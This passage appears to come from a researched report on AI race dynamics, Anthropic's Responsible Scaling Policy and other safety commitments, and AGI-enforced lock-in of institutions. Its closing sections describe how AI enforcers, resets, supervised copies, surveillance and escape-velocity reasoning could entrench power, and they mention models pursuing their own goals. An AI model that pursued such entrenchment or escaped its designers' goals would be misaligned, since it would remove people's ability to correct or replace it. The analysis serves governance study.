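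Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 50 if doom occurs, and the chance of doom is 30 per cent. Two equal firms would each expect to gain 20 (35 minus 15), but five would each expect to lose 1 (14 minus 15). If one of the five dropped out and the risk stayed the same, it would expect to lose 15, because doom would still hurt it. In the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the research (2026), Dziuda says that such firms "may as well participate".

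According to the same account, a firm may gain by credibly committing itself to more safety, because its rivals should then slow down too. This differs from the two-developer game, where a firm bound alone only loses, because firms in the Chicago model can choose how much to spend on speed and need less speed against a slower rival. The next table shows this for the simple race with two firms.

| | Budget share spent on speed (A, B) | Chance that A wins safely | Chance that B wins safely | Chance that AGI is safe |
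|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is bound | 33%, 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| A binds itself to 28% | 28%, 32% | 34% | 36% | 70% |
| A binds itself to 10% | 10%, 23% | 27% | 54% | 81% |
| A rule binds both to 10% | 10%, 10% | 45% | 45% | 90% |

A small unilateral commitment helps firm A slightly, but a large one hurts it, even though firm B slows down. A rule that binds both firms equally is better for each of them and for safety. Bueno de Mesquita therefore warns against attributing companies' calls for regulation purely to public spirit, since a common rule can also serve their own interests.

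His model is limited because it assumes a fixed pool of resources, while real developers can raise more money. Its firms also make their decisions only once, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint. Competition can even make firms too slow to release AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay its release to learn from what happens to its rivals.

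The remedies also have drawbacks. In the model, restricting resources such as computing power can backfire when there are few firms, because the firms would have used some of those resources for safety. Merging firms can reduce the risk, but it gives up the competitive markets that Dafoe listed among the values at stake.

### How much one developer can achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much less one developer's restraint achieves than a common rule. Gan considers three labs in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they devote half their computing power to making AI more capable and get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would stretch the period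 to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. If only one lab slowed to the pace set by that rule, the other two would reduce the share of computing power they devote to making AI more capable from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve.

Gan finds that a small amount of restraint makes rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is large compared with what each lab would have without it. Otherwise, they speed up. The prize must be more than three times as large with three labs, and more than eight times as large with four.

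The 75 per cent is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk starts at 25 per cent, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent. If it starts below about 12 per cent, the model cannot explain why labs would race as fast as Gan assumes. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, though these do not assume such a fast race. The comparison between one lab and all three is therefore more useful than the probabilities themselves.

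Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, such an accord leaves every lab with the same reason to race. Even if audits led each lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would also speed up, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent.

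If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would choose the same slower pace as under a common rule. But labs would have to publish everything without delay, and foreign rivals could read it too.

### The lock-in paradox

A rule that restrains every competitor needs a powerful enforcer, which may itself be dangerous. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses this problem in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He fears lock-in, an event that greatly reduces the number of likely long-run outcomes, and especially the lock-in of one set of values. Ideally, he thinks, people would spend centuries debating what a good future is before doing anything irreversible. But if competition is unrestrained, followers of the ideologies that produce the strongest armies may suppress the others before that debate is finished. MacAskill concludes that people must lock in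 some institutions to prevent a deeper lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox.

According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, William MacAskill favours institutions such as free speech, fairly free migration, and charter cities, which can try out different ways of living. He also considers international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market.

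The paradox is less strange than it sounds. In Holmes's example, one generation protects the choices of a third by limiting the second.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on the day the book came out. He agrees that competition may eventually make everyone's values alike, but thinks this would happen much sooner under a central power strong enough to regulate competition. MacAskill's remedy could therefore create the kind of ruler he fears. Hanson also suspects that many people want to limit competition because they believe their own values are best and doubt that those values would win. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) asks who authorised MacAskill and his movement to legislate for humanity. Like Seip, it asks whether people who talk of binding themselves really mean to bind others.

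Hanson's reply is stronger against some of MacAskill's proposals than against others. Countries can protect free speech and admit migrants without a world authority. But limiting the population of China or India, or holding back competition between nations for centuries, would require an authority that could overrule any government, and MacAskill would need to explain who could remove that authority.

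But unregulated competition does not guarantee that power stays dispersed, since one competitor may conquer the rest. Hanson doubts that a single group could use AI to take over quickly. If he is right, rivals would have time to respond, which weakens the case for a strong regulator. If a quick takeover is possible, though, the winner of an unregulated race could become the central power he fears.

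The risk that competition between AI developers permanently freezes values should be weighed against the risk that a regulator does so. Suppose unregulated competition has a 20 per cent chance of ending in permanently frozen values, and a regulator would reduce this to 5 per cent. The regulator is worth having only if the chance that it freezes values itself is below about 16 per cent. Hanson in effect thinks this chance is high, and he complains that MacAskill did not even consider it.

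Tokugawa Japan gives some support both to concerns about world government and to concerns about competition. Its central government preserved one way of life for two centuries, and it took a foreign competitor to end this. A world government would have no foreign competitors. But Commodore Perry succeeded in opening Japan because he had better guns, and MacAskill fears that humanity's values will be decided in the same way.

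Enforcing rules on AI developers takes less power than enforcing a ban on competition between nations. To enforce a testing requirement or a limit on the speed of development, governments would have to inspect the computers of a fairly small number of companies, but not control what anyone believes. Even so, officials who decide who may build the most powerful AI could favour their allies or themselves, and they would be harder to remove if AI systems did the enforcing. As a safeguard, several governments could carry out the inspections and courts could overrule their decisions, but this would give a developer that broke the rules more time to get ahead.

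## Have AI safety commitments survived competitive pressure?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known attempt by an AI developer to bind itself without waiting for its rivals. Many people read it as a promise to stop building more powerful models whenever the company's safeguards fell behind. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. In the dispute that followed, both sides referred to Ulysses and the mast.

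### A promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, consisted of conditional promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic spelled out ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because it could not yet say what much more capable models would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

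The policy always had an escape clause. At first Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI might help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, extended the clause to much more ordinary situations, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. The locked savings account in the Philippines also had an escape clause, but clients had to show the bank a hospital bill or a death certificate, whereas Anthropic would have decided for itself whether a rival's conduct met the conditions.

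The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without something like the policy. That effort needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public target gave them a reason to cooperate. This is an insider's judgement, but it is plausible. The target was demanding, and Anthropic could meet it without sacrificing more than it considered reasonable.

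Anthropic had already adjusted the policy several times by then. Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from the first year on its page of policy updates, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexible rules. The table shows the main changes that affected how tightly the policy bound the company.

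| Version | Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widened the escape clause; allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each level one level ahead |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removed the pause; turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry |
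| 3.1 | April 2026 | Stated that it remains free to pause when no rule requires it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let its independent trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research; limited the guaranteed readership of full risk reports to 200 employees |

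Not every revision loosened the policy. Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and version 3.2 gave outsiders more power. But version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it. Anthropic justified the change by saying that the threats in question did not depend much on a few employees stealing a model. That may be right, but with such close timing, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company was correcting the standard or just making it easier to meet.

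### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic itself promises to keep its ASL-3 protections and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public but not binding. Anthropic had once expected to require itself, at higher levels, to protect its models from theft by hostile governments, but this protection now appears only among its recommendations for the industry.

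A few promises depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and to keep delaying until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained or it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match them. So when Anthropic has no clear lead, a single competitor that can't make the argument is enough to free it from these commitments. The threshold for "highly capable" is also very high, requiring AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

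Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and newer models are released before such trials finish. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, Anthropic could not meet the highest requirements by itself. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable governments is "currently not possible".

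In the policy document, Anthropic puts more weight on rivals. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

### Karnofsky against the mast

Karnofsky conceded that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. He thought such a commitment had been a mistake. Binding oneself is useful if one can foresee the right action, which he thought was usually impossible in AI. To protect its models against governments on the timescale the old policy implied, Anthropic might have had to stop development for years. He expected some competitors close behind to treat a pause as an opportunity. He also doubted that a pause would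 alarm the public, since the evidence of danger would probably still be unclear when the rule took effect.

Karnofsky also said that the old policy had distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have led to a pause or slowdown, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions.

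On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of its entry-level researchers. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on that risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, based on a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

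The pressure Karnofsky describes is a good reason not to let a company decide alone whether it has triggered its own penalty, but a weaker reason to remove the penalty. The smokers who put money into CARES accounts also had a motive to deny failing, so they had to take a urine test. An independent assessor would have reduced the pressure on Anthropic in the same way. Karnofsky answers that qualified reviewers without ties to the company are hard to find, partly because many of its employees move in the same circles as the people who study AI risk. That was a real obstacle in early 2026, but it is a reason to create such reviewers, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic could do more to help.

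Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but later viewed it more favorably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, but that would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise openly, as it did. They prefer the third option, largely because they had never thought a pause likely.

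They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting to high risk in a Risk Report will not cause the scandal that breaking a promise to pause would. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to leave out of the public reports. It must get an outside review only if it heavily redacts the report on a highly capable model or if its trust requests one. They add that if the problem really is collective action, the company should push harder for regulation.

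### Was it a broken promise?

Other critics were harsher. One recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said that the policy tied the company to a mast and that outsiders should hold it to account. Others said that people had chosen careers because of the policy. These critics accepted that details of the policy would change, but they thought its whole point was the promise to pause. They argued that a promise a company can withdraw whenever it becomes inconvenient was never a commitment. Some also noted that the people making the decision stood to gain financially from the company's growth.

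Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large revisions, that the escape clause had been there from the start, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He also denied that Anthropic could change the policy at will. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and the process took a year.

By Elster's definition, the critics are right that Anthropic never bound itself. Binding oneself requires setting up some process in the outside world, but the board could change the policy after consulting the trust, and no one outside could block the change. Changing it took a year of internal argument and made people trust the company less. The policy was therefore more like the oath Ulysses's crew swore not to kill the cattle than the ropes that tied him to the mast. Anthropic was within its rights to change the text. The critics have a stronger case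 about what the company let people believe, and Karnofsky concedes much of it.

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model, though it had made no promise to do so. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the delay would last at least six weeks while the company improved its security and alignment, and might last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

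This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act carefully without binding itself. It is also a modest sacrifice compared with the multi-year pause the old policy might have required. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have feared a short delay, though other news may have affected the price. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants the law to make every leading developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try out a 14-day wait, which is about what the two-developer game suggests a company acting alone would do.

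### Promises made together

Other developers later made their safeguards depend on their rivals too. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in a revision of its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its own framework that year that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Eleven companies besides Anthropic have adopted such frameworks since 2023, many modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that more companies will now weaken their frameworks and cite Anthropic as an excuse.

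When many companies make the same promise, each should have less fear of being left behind. In 2023 President Biden obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, on matters such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). No company faced a penalty for breaking the commitments.

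Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies averaged 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

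The scores measure disclosure, and companies have reasons to keep security measures secret, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its models. But its rivals could not tell whether it had kept its promise, which removes much of the value of a joint promise on security.

Companies did much better on some commitments than on others. A likely reason is that a published safety test is good publicity and costs little, while strong security is expensive and hard to show to outsiders. Competition cannot explain the difference, since it affected all the commitments.

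The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan modelled, repeats some of this design. Its signatories accepted four layers of control, from internal monitoring to independent audits and a committee of independent directors. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The outside audits improve on 2023, when the companies mostly reported on themselves, but each company can still abandon the accord without breaking any law.

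### Control written into a company's charter

A company can make its promises harder to break by giving power over its board to people who do not profit from breaking them. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust for this purpose. Before the company sold shares to the public, the trust elected four of the company's seven directors (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). The company's certificate of incorporation gave shareholders no way to overrule the trust. Any way of dissolving the trust must therefore be in its own agreement, which is not public. The trust can also stop some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

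The share listing of November 2026 could have given control to investors who wanted faster growth, but Anthropic prevented this. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), its seven founders hold a special share, through a company of their own, that gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes. The founders elect three directors, and the trust still elects the other four. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against profit with less fear of shareholder lawsuits.

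The trust's board majority depends on a seat it does not fully control. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report relaying an article from the news site TechCrunch, explains that special rules apply to one of the trust's four seats. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. The other three seats would not give the trust a majority, so Anthropic's staff could decide who controls the board in a serious dispute between the trust and the founders.

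The trust did not prevent Anthropic from dropping the pause. The trust may have agreed with the change, but the board only had to consult it, not get its consent. The structure protects the company from outside shareholders much better than it protects the safety policy from the company. Financial pressure will also continue. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will ask investors for patience during its first years on the stock market while it burns through billions of dollars.

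Employees can decide such a dispute, as they did at OpenAI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary to raise money, with a cap on what investors could earn, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without its staff. Within five days he had returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

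In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had legal powers over the nonprofit and could have sued. The restructuring completed that October removed the cap on investors' returns. Under it, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors and owns about 26 per cent of the company. OpenAI also agreed with the two states that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

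Nonprofit control survived, though in a weaker form, because two public officials could object. At first, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so it is unclear how often the nonprofit would overrule the company it controls.

### Institutes that an official can remake

Some government commitments are as easy to undo as company policies. The United States set up its AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department in 2023, without a statute of its own. In June 2025, without a vote in Congress, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission that stressed competitiveness and national security.

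The centre kept testing models, and for a while its role grew. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. As models became more capable, officials apparently had their own reasons to want tests.

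But the centre had little protection from those officials. Its director resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By October the administration had added "Super Intelligence" to the centre's name and was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

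Competition with China and between companies may have influenced the centre's first remaking in 2025. The later trouble looks more like a struggle inside the government over who controls a useful body. A statute would partly help. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill, approved by a House committee in June, that would put the centre into law so that a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it. But since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would find it hard to stop a president from replacing the centre's director.

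### Laws that need a vote to undo

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first American law aimed specifically at catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. A developer that ignores its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

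SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking a published promise but does little to deter them from weakening one. Under the same rules, Anthropic could have dropped its commitment to pause by explaining why. It has also put the measures such laws require in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban, cut the maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. Industry groups had argued that the original bill would drive innovation out of the state, so competitive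 pressure weakened this limit before it applied to anyone.

Opponents of such laws have also tried to override them from Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws he considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, though Congress can override one with an ordinary statute. This usually takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, which are hard to get when senators from both parties want to keep their states' powers.

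The European Union's AI Act is harder to change, because the European Commission must propose any amendment and both the Parliament and a large majority of national governments must approve it. They still agreed to delay parts of it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring and credit, which were due to apply in August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to move most of these rules to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. One fair reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were late. The Commission also wanted to lighten the burden on European companies that compete with American and Chinese ones.

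The delay left the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models in place. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice. Those who sign its safety chapter promise not to go ahead with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. They set the criteria for that judgment themselves but have to justify them to a regulator.

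### Why some commitments gave way

Anthropic responded mainly to the competition it expected. It dropped its commitment to pause before any careless rival had overtaken it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed for rivals in their frameworks. This is rational if the others would have gone ahead. But no company has kept such a promise once it became a competitive disadvantage, so nobody knows whether a rival would have slowed down in response.

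The design of the policy also made it fragile. The demands rose with each level, so the promise was easiest to keep while models were least dangerous. Anthropic judged its own models against vague thresholds and had not worked out how to meet the highest requirements. A competitor's restraint would have made a pause easier, but it would not have fixed these flaws. Karnofsky put learning from design flaws ahead of the poor prospects for regulation, which he regarded as old news.

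New information justifies only some of the changes. Anthropic had a good reason to rewrite the thresholds because it had learned that quick tests could not determine whether a model was dangerous. But it still recommends stronger safeguards to the whole industry, so it had not found them unnecessary. The European delay also had a partly technical cause, while the changes at the American centre followed a change of government and then a dispute over control.

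The commitments that lasted were either easy to keep or protected by someone outside the organisation who could block a reversal. Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections, which it could maintain without much difficulty. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control because two attorneys general could object, and California's law survived because US senators would not override it. These are weak tests, however, because California's law mostly requires companies to publish and report information. Of the rules now in force, the European code comes closest to the promise that Anthropic withdrew, but the Commission has been able to punish breaches of the underlying law only since August 2026.

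## Could advanced AI make an entrenched institution impossible to undo?

Outsiders such as attorneys general and senators keep some AI safety commitments in place, but these people retire, lose elections and change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued in *AGI and Lock-In* that AI systems could one day replace human enforcers, and that an institution enforced this way might last for millions of years.

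### How people have escaped entrenched rules

No constitution has bound a country completely, because its founders die and leave enforcement to people with their own aims. Judges reinterpret the text or, as the US Supreme Court did in 2026, overrule their predecessors. Officials disobey orders. In August 1991, hardliners trying to preserve the Soviet Union planned to storm the Russian parliament, but commanders of elite units refused, and the coup collapsed.

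Rivals can also end a regime by invading it. The full version of *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that changes of leader did the most to change communist ideology in the Soviet Union and China. Yet an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. If so, other people usually remove dictators before old age does, and a disloyal army may threaten a regime more than its founder's death.

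People have used these escapes against good rules as well as bad ones. El Salvador's assembly, for example, freed the country's president from a term limit by replacing the judges.

### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could block all these ways of undoing an institution. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and that some group has the money to make an institution last and wants to do so. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, they think it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They claim that this is feasible but don't claim that anyone is likely to do it.

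Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation being "almost impossible to change". The definitions differ over a dictator who could free his subjects tomorrow but never will. Finnveden and colleagues would count this as lock-in because the dictator is able to change course but has only a trivial probability of doing so.

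They acknowledge a drawback of their definition, which is that it does not distinguish a ruler's rash decree from the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and would still listen to a new argument. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to protect future choice.

### Storing a goal

Americans can still read their constitution, but they can no longer ask James Madison how it applies to cases he never imagined. Writing preserves only a little of an author's judgement. An institution with AGI could preserve a mind, either as a digital copy of a human brain, which nobody can yet make, or as an AI system that had questioned its founders at length about difficult cases.

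Computers can correct occasional errors by storing each bit several times and regularly resetting every copy to the majority value. Finnveden calculated how much space it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years, using the error rate of ordinary computer memory and assuming one reset a day.

| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has a 0.4 per cent chance of having survived unchanged |
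| 3 | Roughly a million errors in the whole petabyte |
| 5 | A 99.99 per cent chance of no errors at all |

The institution could keep the data at five sites to guard against fires and earthquakes. Even if each site had a one in a thousand chance of failing on any given day, replacing lost copies within a day would leave a 99.96 per cent chance that at least one copy always existed. Storing five copies of each bit at five sites would take 25 petabytes, a modest amount of storage to protect a few crucial files. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that people or machines keep replacing old hardware.

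### Carrying the goal out

A stored goal has no effect unless someone acts on it. Human officials also want money, status and safety, which limits their loyalty to it. Finnveden and colleagues think AI systems could eventually be more reliable, because designers could give them fewer competing goals, test them in simulated emergencies and perhaps read their thoughts. But nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals their designers intend.

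Even if an AI system starts with the right goal, it has to keep learning about the world, and that learning may change that goal. The institution could therefore reset its systems often and have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones. For an important decision, it could start several copies of the original system and let them discuss the facts.

These copies would also help distinguish a corrupted goal from a sensible response to new information. Forethought's version of the paper suggests giving an original copy a fair summary of what the experienced system now wants. If the original is confident that these new aims break a rule it never wanted broken, the experienced system has probably drifted. Supervisors could also present the same arguments to several copies in different orders and see whether their conclusions differ.

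An institution that could always consult its founders' original views would be like Ulysses's crew consulting a Ulysses who had not yet heard the Sirens. This would help if the song had merely clouded his mind. But the earlier Ulysses also knows less, and an institution that always deferred to its founders' original views could never learn that they were wrong. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their methods could block changes that come from reflection as well as changes that nobody would want. To keep its values from drifting, an institution could go as far as forbidding philosophy, or halting technological progress so that no unfamiliar questions came up.

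### Preventing disruption

The last step assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Natural disasters would hardly threaten it, because it could keep copies of everything it needed around the world. Asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions do global damage mainly by blocking sunlight, but AI systems could keep running on nuclear power.

Rebels would also have a hard time, because soldiers couldn't bring down the institution by refusing to fire if its weapons operated themselves. The institution could even assign an AI system to watch each citizen. Forethought's version reports that renting chips with probably at least as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and that the price was likely to fall. Less surveillance might be enough, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction,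 forming a rival of similar strength or leaving to settle space. The main threat it might not be able to prevent is an alien civilisation, which could be just as powerful.

Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about storage and disruption as solid and the one about carrying out goals as less certain. But the argument about disruption relies on loyal AI systems to do the watching and fighting, so it is only as strong as the argument for their loyalty.

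### Constitutions and treaties with AI enforcers

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, describes how a dominant country, company or alliance could use these methods to entrench a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives this AGI power to enforce the constitution, for example by building all military and police robots to obey the text and to consult the AGI in disputes.
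3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that the systems now in charge still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step, consulting a stored original, to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of asking the Supreme Court. El Salvador's assembly dismissed judges in 2021, but dismissing them would have achieved nothing if robots had been taking their instructions from a stored original.

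A single country could do the same at home without dominating the world. The arrangement might then last as long as the country could keep its rivals out.

Two countries could also use AI to enforce a treaty. Guest and co-authors (2026) warn that other states may take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see its AI development as a severe enough threat, and they discuss how the United States could credibly commit to restraint. A promise would do little to reassure those states, for the same reason that Schelling's kidnapper could not trust his prisoner. If every military and police robot in both countries refused to break the treaty, neither government could cheat by giving an order. Both might gain by avoiding a war or an arms race.

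Each country would need proof that the other's robots were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. Inspectors would also have to be sure they had seen every robot, and better methods of reading AI systems would not guarantee that.

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests using AI to arbitrate and enforce some private agreements too, because courts may not enforce a contract to share future windfalls. Not all of these commitments would have to be permanent, and MacAskill says the desirable treaties might not be permanent either.

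### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution could become permanent even if it can only secure itself for a limited time at first. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for 10 years. They use that time to develop ways of staying in power for another 20, and use those 20 to secure a further 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to escape Earth's gravity.

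Suppose the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period. If every period lasts 10 years, they have practically no chance of staying in power for 10,000 years. If the first period lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, ten periods take them past 10,000 years, and they have a 35 per cent chance of lasting that long. Their chance of lasting twenty periods, or about 10 million years, is 12 per cent. Longer periods alone can therefore keep them in power for a very long time, but not forever. If the risk also halves with each period, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

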